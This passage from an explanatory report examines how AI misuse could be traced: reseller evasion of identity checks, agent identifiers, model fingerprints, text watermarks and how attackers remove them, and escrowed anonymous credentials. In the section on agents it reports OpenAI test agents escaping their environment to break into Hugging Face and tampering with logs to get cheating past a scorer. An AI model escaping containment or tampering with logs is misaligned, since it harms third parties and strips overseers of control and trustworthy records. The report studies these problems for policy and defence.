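| Microsoft's digital signature on malicious software | Detailed identity validation | $5,000–9,000 |

The phone prices are averages for the year to July 2025. The Indonesian figure is what brokers pay for the work, so the final buyer presumably pays more. The last row covers a complete criminal service, and its price also reflects how much ransomware gangs gain from it.

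### Forged and stolen papers

The best-documented recent case of criminals defeating identity checks on a large scale involved software signing, not AI accounts. Microsoft issues digital certificates that developers use to sign their programs, so that a computer can tell where a program came from. Applicants must first prove their identity. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that a group it calls Fox Tempest used invented identities and impersonated real organisations to open hundreds of accounts. The group then signed other criminals' malicious software for a fee.

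The group obtained more than 1,000 certificates. Microsoft (2026) thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. A court opinion summarised by internetcases also mentions shell companies and forged government IDs. The court noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 without stopping the group.

Microsoft hasn't said how many false applications it rejected, so the case doesn't give a failure rate. AI companies don't appear to publish one for their document and selfie checks either. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that sellers are using synthetic documents as well as stand-ins to get past Claude's checks, but doesn't say how often they succeed. A provider should measure the failure rate before telling the police that its accounts have "verified" names.

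### Records that stop at a company

A reseller can hide its users from the AI company without forging anything. Okta, which sells login software, found services offering AI access at 70% to 90% off. One told its customers that it sent each request through one of a pool of accounts. It had 881 users, but the AI company's records would have shown only the pooled accounts. Many such services take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details.

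Most customers of unofficial resellers probably just want cheap or unrestricted access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found 17 such resellers used by the researchers behind 187 academic papers. It also found evidence that some resellers supply a different model from the one they advertise. A suspect could therefore tell the police truthfully which model he thought he was using and send them to the wrong provider.

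Resellers also adapt when providers become stricter. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some have set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon.

If staff at an honest company share a key, the provider may also be unable to tell which of them is using the service, although Azure's terms make the customer responsible for controlling who uses it.

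If the provider or reseller is in a country that won't cooperate, the police may never see its records. A national law can also move the trade elsewhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian phone verifications in September 2025, but sellers based in Russia kept supplying numbers from other countries. Even a correct name may not lead to an arrest. An American court would struggle to bring the defendant in Iran to trial, even if Microsoft was certain of his identity.

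### The innocent account holder

The first sign of trouble for an innocent customer may be an enormous bill or a warning from the provider. According to Microsoft's complaint, its staff review suspicious content, email the customer and usually allow time to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft may suspend the customer instead. If a thief has used a firm's key all weekend, the firm could easily look like a severe and repeated offender.

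The police might then search the account holder's home or seize her computer. The Indonesian woman would be in a particularly weak position because she opened the account and took money for it, even if she didn't know someone would use it for fraud.

Searching for text creates a further risk of false matches. Suppose the police in Leeds ask a provider with 50 million accounts to find whoever wrote the widower's love letters. Its software finds the right account 95% of the time and wrongly picks out one innocent account in a million, which would be very accurate. It would still flag about 50 innocent people, so the chance that any particular flagged account was the right one would be

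0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 2%.

If the police had separate evidence that the fraudster was one of the provider's 20,000 users in a particular town, they would expect only 0.02 false matches there, and a match would be right about 98% of the time. The software is the same in both cases, so the second match is convincing because of the evidence the police already had.

Before treating a record as proof, investigators therefore need evidence that the account holder controlled the account when the messages were written. The provider can compare the devices, locations and hours of use with the account's earlier use. The police can ask who else had the password and whether the key had leaked. They would also want evidence from outside the provider, such as the fake dating profile on the suspect's phone or the £30,000 in her bank account. Even the money isn't conclusive, because somebody who rents out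 an AI account may also rent out a bank account.

### Is evasion a good argument against registration?

Critics can fairly say that the criminals who matter most will get around a register. Supporters reply that evasion costs money, leaves further traces and is too much trouble for careless offenders. The cases support parts of this reply.

As with Denmark's fake shops, cost is best at deterring people who need many accounts. A thousand text-message verifications would cost about $100 with British numbers and $4,930 with Japanese ones. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, and think that expensive SIM cards probably reduce abuse. But a fraudster can often register in a cheap country and operate in an expensive one. The malware author who used a new ChatGPT account for each improvement could have had 30 accounts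 opened at Indonesian rates for about $90. Every price in the table, except perhaps the last, is trivial to a fraudster who expects £30,000 from one widower.

Fox Tempest's prices would have deterred petty criminals, but ransomware gangs paid them, and the service earned millions. Microsoft hindered the service by closing accounts, tightening verification and seizing its website in May 2026. Customers then complained that they couldn't get access, and the group tried to move them to another signing service.

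Using stolen keys or pooled accounts is cheaper than paying the provider, so the argument that registration makes evasion expensive fails in these cases. Stricter identity checks might raise the prices of these keys and accounts by making accounts harder to replace. Researchers could test this by tracking the price of verified AI accounts, as Cambridge does for phone verifications.

The argument about further traces is stronger. Fox Tempest did all its signing through an email address linked to a very small number of internet addresses. Criminal services also keep customer records, which can leak. A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the emails, payment data and subscription details of roughly 19,000 users. But the police can't count on such a leak, and in the Microsoft case the trail led to the suppliers before it led to the users.

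Some offenders are careless. "Fiz" was careless on programming websites, and Microsoft benefited from that without a register of AI users. Registration makes a difference only for offenders who would sign up in their own names and whom investigators wouldn't otherwise find. There are probably a fair number of them, mostly among people who commit fraud or make threats on impulse, and few among the organised groups in these cases.

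### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. When an agent causes harm, the registered person may have given it an innocent instruction, and better identity checks can't solve that problem.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as an aircraft's registration refers to one aeroplane rather than to every Boeing 747. Investigators could use the identifier to find out which instance was involved in an incident and whom to ask about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding a signed record of who sent the agent and what it may do. In this design, one digital certificate identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third states that this user has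 authorised this agent within certain limits.

Suppose Amira, who runs a travel agency, tells an AI agent to compare hotel prices and spend up to £2,000 by Friday. It passes part of the task to a second agent, which comes across a password on a public web page and uses it to open a hotel's private price list.

| Step | What the signed records would show | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
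| Amira gives the instruction | Her account, the spending limit and the deadline | Whether a thief was using her account |
| The first agent starts work | The provider and the session | Why the agent chose its plan |
| It passes on part of the task | Which agent received it, with what permission | Any misleading web page that influenced the agents |
| The second agent uses the password | Nothing, if it doesn't present its own certificate | That an agent logged in at all |

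The records would help Amira, because they would show that she never authorised anyone to open private files. If the second agent identified itself, the hotel could also use them to find out whom to contact. But a website can demand a certificate only from visitors who enter in the intended way. An agent that breaks in with somebody else's password would look like the password's owner. The certificate could also be wrong about the agent, because a company that runs a model for others may lie about which model it is, as Ansari points out.

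A register of customers would have contained no relevant name in the most serious known case, because no customer was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had no plans to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

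Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Early accounts attributed them to one or two agents, but investigators with access to OpenAI's systems later found that about 700 had taken part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Identifiers would have made the agents easy to count only if the agents had presented them during the attack.

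The break-in has already influenced legislation. In September 2026, two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the US standards agency for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. For an attack like this one, a record of the agent's builder would be more useful than a record of users.

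AI companies could also record which employee starts each internal test and what the agents are allowed to do. They would have to keep those logs out of the agents' reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs while working out how to make a test's scoring system accept their cheating.

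## Can a copied model or a piece of output be traced to its recipient?

A developer can hide a different mark in each copy of a model, so that a leaked copy identifies whoever first received it. A provider can also hide a number identifying the user in the text its model writes, but rewriting the text often destroys the number. Neither method works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded without marks.

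### A register that lasted a week

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and invited people to apply for the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the company usually gave access only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, so it presumably had a list of everyone with a copy, much like a register of transfers. About a week after applications opened, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

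After the model leaked, the list no longer showed who had it. The list might still have helped Meta find the person who leaked it, but if every applicant received the same file, Meta could not have used the file to tell which of them was responsible.

In 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. It turned out to be a private model that the French company Mistral had shared with early customers. Mistral blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers", according to Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*.

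Developers still use lists like Meta's. On Hugging Face, they can "gate" a model so that users must log in, share their username and email address, and accept the developer's terms before downloading it. The developer can approve each request by hand or have the website approve requests automatically. Gating creates a register of transfers, but many models are not gated, an email address is weak proof of identity, and anyone given access can upload the files elsewhere.

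By late 2026, the best models available this way were only some months behind the best closed ones. Some need little hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Developers have tried to make open-weight models forget dangerous knowledge before releasing them, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

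### A different secret in each copy

Meta could have learned more from the leaked file if each applicant's copy had contained its own fingerprint. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to make such fingerprints. The developer writes secret prompts that look like ordinary questions and pairs each with a sensible response that the model would rarely produce. When asked what to drink with breakfast, for example, a marked copy might output "buttermilk" where an unmarked one would output "coffee". The developer then trains the copy on these pairs until it reliably produces the secret responses.

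Suppose a developer sends a model to a hospital, a bank and a university, and trains three of six secret responses into each copy.

| Secret prompt | Hospital's copy | Bank's copy | University's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret response | Secret response | Ordinary answer |
| 2 | Secret response | Ordinary answer | Secret response |
| 3 | Ordinary answer | Secret response | Secret response |
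| 4 | Secret response | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
| 5 | Ordinary answer | Secret response | Ordinary answer |
| 6 | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Secret response |

A suspicious chatbot then appears online. The developer tries all six prompts and gets the secret response to prompts 1, 2 and 4. The hospital's copy is the likely source because it matches on all three, while the bank's and the university's copies match on one each. If further training had erased the response to prompt 4, the hospital would still lead by two matches to one.

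The copies share some secrets to make it harder for recipients to cheat together. If every secret belonged to a single copy, the hospital and the bank could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the two disagreed, which would hide every fingerprint. With the secrets in the table, the copies would disagree on prompts 2 to 5 but give the same strange answer to prompt 1, so neither recipient would notice it. The developer would count one match for each of them and none for the university. But if all three recipients cooperated, they would avoid being traced, because no secret is in all three copies.

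A real scheme therefore needs many more secrets. Nasery and colleagues considered 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of containing any particular secret. With 2,048 secrets, three colluding recipients would share about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 of them. An innocent recipient would have only about seven of those 29, so the developer could tell that recipient from the colluders. In tests of several ways of colluding, a scheme with more than about 2,048 secrets identified at least one of the three colluders almost every time. The number of secrets required rises steeply as more recipients collude, although running many copies for every question would also be expensive for them.

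### Do the marks survive?

Fingerprints survive ordinary changes to a model fairly well. When Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 secrets into a small Llama model and then trained it further on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the secrets remained. With 8,192 secrets, more than 60% remained.

Liu and colleagues mark each recipient's copy of a model without training each copy separately. They give every recipient a 16-digit code, with four possible values for each digit, and train 64 small add-ons, one for each value of each digit. To make a new copy, the developer merges the 16 add-ons that match the recipient's code into the model. To trace a leaked copy, the developer can look for the add-ons in its weights or watch how it processes secret prompts.

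Researchers with access to the weights identified every unaltered copy among as many as 10,000 recipients. From the model's text alone, they recovered the whole code in 234 of 240 trials. Further training left at least 98% of the code's digits readable. The marked models kept about 97% of the original models' accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading, a small loss, but one that paying customers might notice.

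Recipients can also average the weights of several copies to blur the codes. Among 100 recipients, the 16-digit code could identify every member of a group of 20 that did this. Among 10,000, it could do so only for groups of up to five, because more combinations of recipients could have produced the same blurred code. Codes that required more add-ons raised the limit to 20. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead describes copies designed so that combining them produces a model that doesn't work.

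Most of these tests were run by the people who designed the marks, and independent attackers may try harder. *EverTracer* (2025) presents a fingerprint that survived merging with other models and the removal of some weights, but acknowledges that it tested only a limited range of changes and that nobody had systematically studied attempts to erase the memorised material. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could evade ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. Eight of the schemes failed every check, including one Nasery had helped design earlier that year. Those attacks worked against a developer who could only query the model from outside. A developer who obtains the leaked weights has more to examine, so the later results from Liu and colleagues don't contradict these findings.

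A fingerprint can also identify the wrong recipient. *LineageMark* (2026) compared two methods of marking weights by testing a model with 200 keys that should not have matched. One method wrongly accepted 176 of them and the other accepted one. The paper proposed the method that did better, but the gap is large enough that a court should ask for the false-match rate before relying on any fingerprint.

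### The first recipient and the last user

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the first recipient, as an American gun trace usually identifies only the first retail buyer. A fingerprint in Mistral's leaked model could have pointed to the customer but not to the employee who leaked it. The fingerprint would have been the same if a thief had copied the weights from the customer's computers. It also wouldn't have shown who downloaded the model afterwards or what they did with it.

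A fingerprint of this kind is also difficult to use in a fraud investigation, because checking it requires the weights or a way to query the model. If the Leeds fraudster ran a leaked copy on his own laptop, the police would have neither until they had found him and seized the laptop. They could then use the fingerprint to learn which recipient's copy had leaked. If they found the same fingerprint on the laptops of fifty fraudsters, they would have good reason to investigate that recipient, much as police investigate a gun shop whose guns keep appearing at crime scenes.

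A developer can make each copy of an image model mark its output. *The Stable Signature* (2023) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of an image generator so that every picture carried a hidden signature belonging to that copy's recipient. Investigators could then trace a picture to a recipient without seeing the model. The tests produced no wrong identifications, but the share of pictures traced fell as the number of possible recipients grew, because the researchers had to require a closer match to avoid identifying the wrong recipient.

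### Hiding a user number in text

A company that runs its own model can watermark the model's text instead of marking its weights. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In a common type of watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green. The text looks normal to readers, but someone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of anything written by a person and more than half of watermarked text.

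To include a user number, the provider writes it in binary, as a string of zeros and ones. Each digit determines which half of the vocabulary the model favours at certain points in the text. A detector later recovers each digit by taking a majority vote across those points. A provider with 50 million users needs 26 digits, since 2²⁶ is about 67 million.

Longer numbers need longer texts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, measured how often they could recover every digit from unedited text.

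| Binary digits | Possible users | 100 tokens (about 75 words) | 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 500 tokens (about 375 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 92.8% | 99.0% | – |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 48.0% | 89.4% | – |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | – | 25.6% | 89.3% |

A love letter of 150 words would probably be long enough to identify one of 50 million users, but a text message saying "I miss you, darling" would not. The police in Leeds might be able to combine many short messages if they were all written using the same account.

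Editing is a bigger obstacle to tracing. Park and colleagues recovered a 16-digit number from 200 tokens 86% of the time after replacing a tenth of the tokens with synonyms. The rate was 37% after translating the text into French and back, and between 49% and 87% after using a paraphrasing program, depending on how heavily it rewrote the text. Longer numbers were harder to recover after editing. With 32 digits, replacing a tenth of the tokens cut the rate to 32%, and replacing a fifth cut it to less than 3%.

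Other researchers got worse results. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested seven schemes with 32-digit binary numbers, using settings that barely affected the quality of the text. After a small commercial model paraphrased the text, the detector got each digit right about half the time, no better than chance. They didn't test the scheme from Park and colleagues, which might have done better. *MirrorMark* (2026) also concludes that reading a user number after heavy rewriting remains unsolved.

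The Leeds fraudster could therefore remove the watermark by asking an open-weight model to rephrase his letters. He might even remove it by accident, for example by translating them. Using an open-weight model from the start would be simpler, because the person running it can usually leave out the software that adds the watermark.

### Fifty million comparisons

Like a search of a provider's logs, a watermark check produces more false matches as the number of users grows, a problem that Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, examined in detail. Suppose each user has a separate secret green list, and the police compare a letter written by a person with all of them. If the chance of a false match with any one user is α, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N users is

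1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

To keep this down to 1% with 50 million users, α would have to be about one in 5 billion.

The provider can achieve such a low rate by requiring a larger surplus of green tokens, but it then needs a longer text. Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked letter are green, compared with 50% in ordinary writing. The surplus in a letter of T tokens is then about 0.3 × √T standard deviations. The table shows how long a typical letter must be to pass the test if the provider accepts a 1% overall chance of a false match.

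| Users compared | Allowed false-match rate per user | Standard deviations required | Length of letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 60 tokens (45 words) |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 3.29 | 120 tokens (90 words) |
| 50 million | 1 in 5 billion | 6.25 | 434 tokens (about 325 words) |

At these lengths, about half of genuine letters would still fail the test. The police would need much less text if other evidence had already narrowed the search to 20 people.

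Hiding a single number in the text, as Park and colleagues do, avoids 50 million comparisons but creates a similar problem. A simple detector produces a number from any text, even one that no model wrote. If 50 million of the 67 million possible numbers belong to users, about 75% of letters written by people would appear to match a user. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that earlier tests largely failed to measure this because they used only watermarked text. A provider can add k binary check digits, which would all be right by chance in only one text in 2ᵏ. Twenty check digits would reduce false matches to fewer than one letter in a million, but the provider would have to hide 46 digits instead of 26. Park and colleagues needed about 300 words to recover 48 digits 93% of the time.

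These calculations also assume that ordinary writing behaves like a series of coin tosses, which it doesn't always do. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran a million checks on Wikipedia text and found far more false matches than the theory predicted, partly because repeated phrases were counted as new evidence each time. Better statistics and counting each repeated sequence only once removed most of the error. *TextSeal* (2026) also used a million Wikipedia passages to check its false-match rate. But a test of that size can't directly confirm a rate of one in 5 billion, so a claim of that rate would still depend on the theory.

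Somebody might also forge a watermark. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) warns that a forged user number could incriminate a particular person. As with a stolen API key, investigators would need other evidence that the account holder had written the text.

### Searching the logs instead

If the Leeds letters are unedited and the provider still has its usage logs, a distinctive 20-word sentence may be enough to find the account. Tracing them by watermark would require a much longer passage. Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that providers search for passages with a similar meaning, which would still work after paraphrasing. But a looser search will find more innocent people, since thousands of users may have asked for a love letter to a widower.

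The main advantage of a watermark is that it lasts as long as the text. If the widower complains after five months, OpenAI may have deleted its abuse-monitoring log, but any watermark in his letters will still be there. A provider that kept its secret key and a list of user numbers could still find the account. A watermark in the choice of words also survives being pasted into a chat window, unlike the hidden labels that China requires in a file's metadata.

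A watermark may also be less intrusive. Fu and Russell argue that it could let a provider find and close accounts that send spam without monitoring every customer's requests. But they warn that it could expose someone who used a model to disguise their writing style and stay anonymous. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a watermark that lets researchers estimate how much of a large collection of texts came from a model. It is designed to limit how much anyone can learn from a single text, so it would be of little use for tracing a crime.

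### Which models could a transfer register cover?

A register of transfers is most likely to work when a developer gives a model's weights to a few recipients under contract, such as early customers, cloud companies that host the model, or government laboratories. The developer can check who the recipients are, mark every copy, and write penalties for leaks into the agreement.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a contract of this kind. A company that wants to offer a model to the public puts down a deposit and receives a fingerprinted copy. It must ask for permission each time it uses the model. Testers pose as ordinary customers and send secret prompts, and the company loses money if it answers one without permission. Each prompt works only once, because the company can block it once it knows what it is. The authors work for Sentient, which is developing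 the scheme. The scheme covers only companies that offer the model to outsiders, so testers could not catch a recipient who used it privately to plan a crime.

The register would also need to check identities. The 16-digit code from Liu and colleagues could trace groups of up to five among 10,000 recipients, so one person who obtained six copies under six names might be able to obscure the marks without accomplices. Signing up under six names would be easy if registration required only an email address.

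Liu and colleagues also assume that the developer keeps the original, unmarked weights secret, which rules out models that are already public. A developer could add fingerprints to its next release and record everyone who downloads it, but it couldn't fingerprint the copies of older models on other people's computers. Anyone who wanted to stay off the register could keep using an older model and would miss only the improvements made since its release.

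## Can users stay anonymous until misuse is shown?

An AI provider can let its users stay anonymous and still make it possible for the police to identify them later. A user can prove to the provider, without giving a name, that somebody has checked their passport, and a separate body can recover the name if a court orders it. Cryptographers published a practical design for this in 2001, but no AI provider appears to use one. Most of the anonymous systems that companies have tested recently can limit what a user does, and some can ban a user, but none of these lets the police find out who the user is.

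Kilian and Petrank named the idea in *Identity Escrow* (1997). In their version, the user gives the provider only scrambled information from which an authorised third party could work out the user's identity. The provider is guaranteed that this would work, and the third party doesn't have to do anything until someone needs the user's name.

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) drew on two older inventions. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials, digital certificates that prove a right without revealing who holds them. In 1991 he and a colleague introduced group signatures, which let any member of a group sign a message. Readers can confirm that a member signed it but can't tell which one unless somebody "opens" the signature.

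### A name that only the opener can read

Suppose Owen wants to use a chatbot whose provider accepts such credentials. He first shows his passport to an issuer, which might be a bank or a government office. His phone creates a secret number, which stays on the phone, and calculates a second number from it. The issuer records the second number beside Owen's name and signs a credential for him.

When Owen starts a session, his phone sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that he holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. Each proof looks different, so the provider can't tell whether two came from the same person. The phone also sends Owen's registered number, encrypted so that only a separate body, the opener, can read it. The proof also shows that the encrypted number matches the credential, so Owen can't substitute someone else's.

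The provider keeps the encrypted number with its log of the session. If the police get a court order, the opener decrypts the number and the issuer looks up the matching name.

A toy example shows how the encryption works. All the arithmetic is modulo 23 (divide by 23 and keep only the remainder). The opener chooses a secret, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. Owen's registered number is 9. For each session, his phone picks a new random number r and sends the provider two numbers, 2ʳ and 9 × 8ʳ. The opener raises the first to the power of 3, which gives 8ʳ, and divides the second by that to recover 9.

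| Session | r (known only to Owen's phone) | What the provider receives | What the opener calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 16 and 18 | 16³ = 2, and 18 ÷ 2 = 9 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 13 and 16 | 13³ = 12, and 16 ÷ 12 = 9 |
| Friday | 9 | 6 and 12 | 6³ = 9, and 12 ÷ 9 = 9 |

Dividing 16 by 12 gives 9 here because 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. The provider sees three pairs with nothing obvious in common, while the opener gets 9 every time. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find the opener's secret by trial and error.

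The design by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also lets the user and the provider agree on a text stating when the opener may act. The encryption depends on that text, so if the provider later presents a looser text, the opener's check fails. A user can choose a version that nobody can open, if the provider accepts it. Few people negotiate with AI companies, so the provider or the law would write the conditions.

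Each party would know only part of the story.

| Party | What it knows before a court order | What it learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Owen's name and registered number, but not where he uses the credential | That a court wanted his name |
| AI provider | What he typed, and that he holds a valid credential | Nothing, unless somebody tells it |
| Opener | Nothing about Owen | His registered number, and the grounds for the order |
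| Police | The crime, and perhaps the session | His name |

Under this arrangement, a court would usually have to decide whether to reveal a user's name on suspicion, before misuse had been shown, because the police usually want the name so that they can investigate. The name would still be only a lead, and the police would get it only if the provider had kept the encrypted number.

### Three sessions

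Suppose Owen plans to extort money from a hospital. On Monday he asks the chatbot how to break into the hospital's network, on Wednesday he asks for a program that locks its files, and on Friday he asks for a ransom note. He words the first two requests carefully, and the provider's software flags only the third.

The police can have Friday's session opened, but they won't know that Monday's and Wednesday's sessions were the same user's, because the proofs don't match. To find them from the credentials alone, the opener would have to decrypt every session from that week, including those of thousands of innocent people, which is the kind of search escrow is supposed to prevent.

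In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system, a user can have a lasting pseudonym with each organisation, and organisations can't link their pseudonyms for the same person even if they cooperate. An AI provider would then know that several requests came from the same customer, but not who the customer was. For AI this seems clearly better than a system in which requests can't be linked, since providers say that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions.

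Other designs have no opener. The simplest uses blind signatures. Owen's phone picks a random serial number and disguises it, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the phone removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. The signed number is a token Owen can use for one session. The provider can check that the token is genuine and unused, but neither the provider nor the issuer can tell whose it is.

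A rate-limited credential saves Owen from fetching a new token each time. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes one that a person can use a fixed number of times without the uses being linked to each other. A provider could use it to allow everyone 50 sessions a day without knowing who they are.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes that each issuer give a person at most one, and that the credential produce a different pseudonym for every service. A service could then ban a user without learning their name. Neither the services nor the issuer could track users across services, even if they pooled their records.

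The table assumes that the provider has nothing to go on except the credential.

| Design | Can the provider link the three sessions? | Can it block Owen? | Can anybody reveal his name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a checked passport | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the provider's or its contractor's records |
| Escrow, new proof each time | No | Not by itself | Yes, through the opener and the issuer |
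| Escrow with a lasting pseudonym | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the opener and the issuer |
| Blind-signed tokens | No | No, he can spend another token | No |
| Rate-limited credential | No | Only once he reaches the limit | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes, until he gets one from another issuer | No |

The "no" answers are deliberate. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, rules out lists of banned users because a provider can't list people it can't recognise.

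Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. If there were five, Owen could collect five credentials and still have access after four bans. The malware author who kept opening new ChatGPT accounts would soon have run out of credentials. But a person who needs one account for one crime would lose only that account, and his victim couldn't sue him without identifying him. Adler and colleagues recognise this problem in the case of AI agents, where a personhood credential alone doesn't identify the person behind the agent.

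### Anonymity that ends by itself

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also describe a credential that exposes its owner without any opener if he uses it twice. The owner has a secret x and the credential contains a random number s. Each time he uses it, the other side sends a random number c and he must reply with

r = c × x + s.

A single reply reveals nothing useful about x, because s hides it, but anyone who has two replies can calculate x. For example, if x is 7 and s is 20, the reply to c = 3 is 41 and the reply to c = 5 is 55, so x is (55 − 41) / (5 − 3) = 7. In the full design, whoever learns the secret can use all the owner's credentials, which is a strong reason not to cheat.

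This is the strictest form of anonymity until misuse is shown, because the misuse itself reveals the culprit and nobody has to be trusted with a key. An AI company could use it to stop people from claiming a free trial twice. But it works only for misuse that arithmetic can detect, and arithmetic can't distinguish a ransom note from a scene in a crime novel.

### What has been tried?

The largest project is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing official documents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026 and certain private companies to accept it a year later. Using it is voluntary, and a user can disclose a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name or date of birth. An AI provider could accept that as an age check, but if it received nothing else,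 a court would have no encrypted name to open.

Almost every EU country will be late in launching its digital identity wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Failed tests help explain the delay. At an event in late 2025, 74% of tests between different participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the EU's reference software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

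Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, but the first version won't support logging in under a pseudonym. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* also cites a study for the national consumer federation, which found that services could link a person's activity across all of them by pooling the signed credentials they receive. If one of those services were a bank, the others could presumably learn the person's name too, with no court involved.

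Work on rate-limited credentials also had a setback in July 2026, when the IETF group developing the credential that Yun and colleagues describe abandoned it. According to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against quantum computers. It is now looking at alternatives. Earlier, in October 2025, Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed using anonymous credentials to limit traffic from AI agents without tracking their users. The company, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, also runs a public test, Cloudflare's *ACT Demo*, in which people collect and spend anonymous credits.

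In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed letting users of AI services deposit money once through a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and then send paid requests that the provider couldn't link to the deposit or to each other. omarespejel, a former engineer at Hugging Face, replied that the provider would still see the length and timing of each answer, and might use those to group a user's requests. Another comment pointed out that the deposit itself is public. If the user bought the cryptocurrency from an exchange that checks identities, somebody could find out that he uses the service, though not what he asks.

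Companies already sell anonymising proxies, which pass a customer's prompts to the AI company without the customer's name or internet address. Some also accept anonymous payment. A proxy looks like any other reseller to the AI company. A proxy that checked its customers' passports and revealed a name only on a court order would be a crude kind of identity escrow, but its users would have to rely on its promises rather than on encryption.

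### What the prompts give away

Hiding a user's name does little if their questions identify them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a provider could match anonymous conversations to customers whose earlier conversations it had. Their software converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for the closest match.

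It correctly identified between 50% and 75% of about 30 programmers from at least one conversation, and up to about 10% of users in groups of 500 to 1,500 on a general chatbot. Random guessing identified no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the chatbot users. Programmers are probably easier to recognise because they return to the same projects and the data included more conversations for each of them. Software that removed names and disguised writing style made little difference, since it didn't change what the conversations were about.

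These results are bad for privacy, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone. The researchers set the software to wrongly match up to 10% of people who weren't in the provider's records. Suppose 1,000 known customers and 1,000 strangers use a general chatbot anonymously. The provider would correctly identify about 100 customers and wrongly match about 100 strangers, so at best half of its matches would be correct, and fewer if it also confused some customers with each other.

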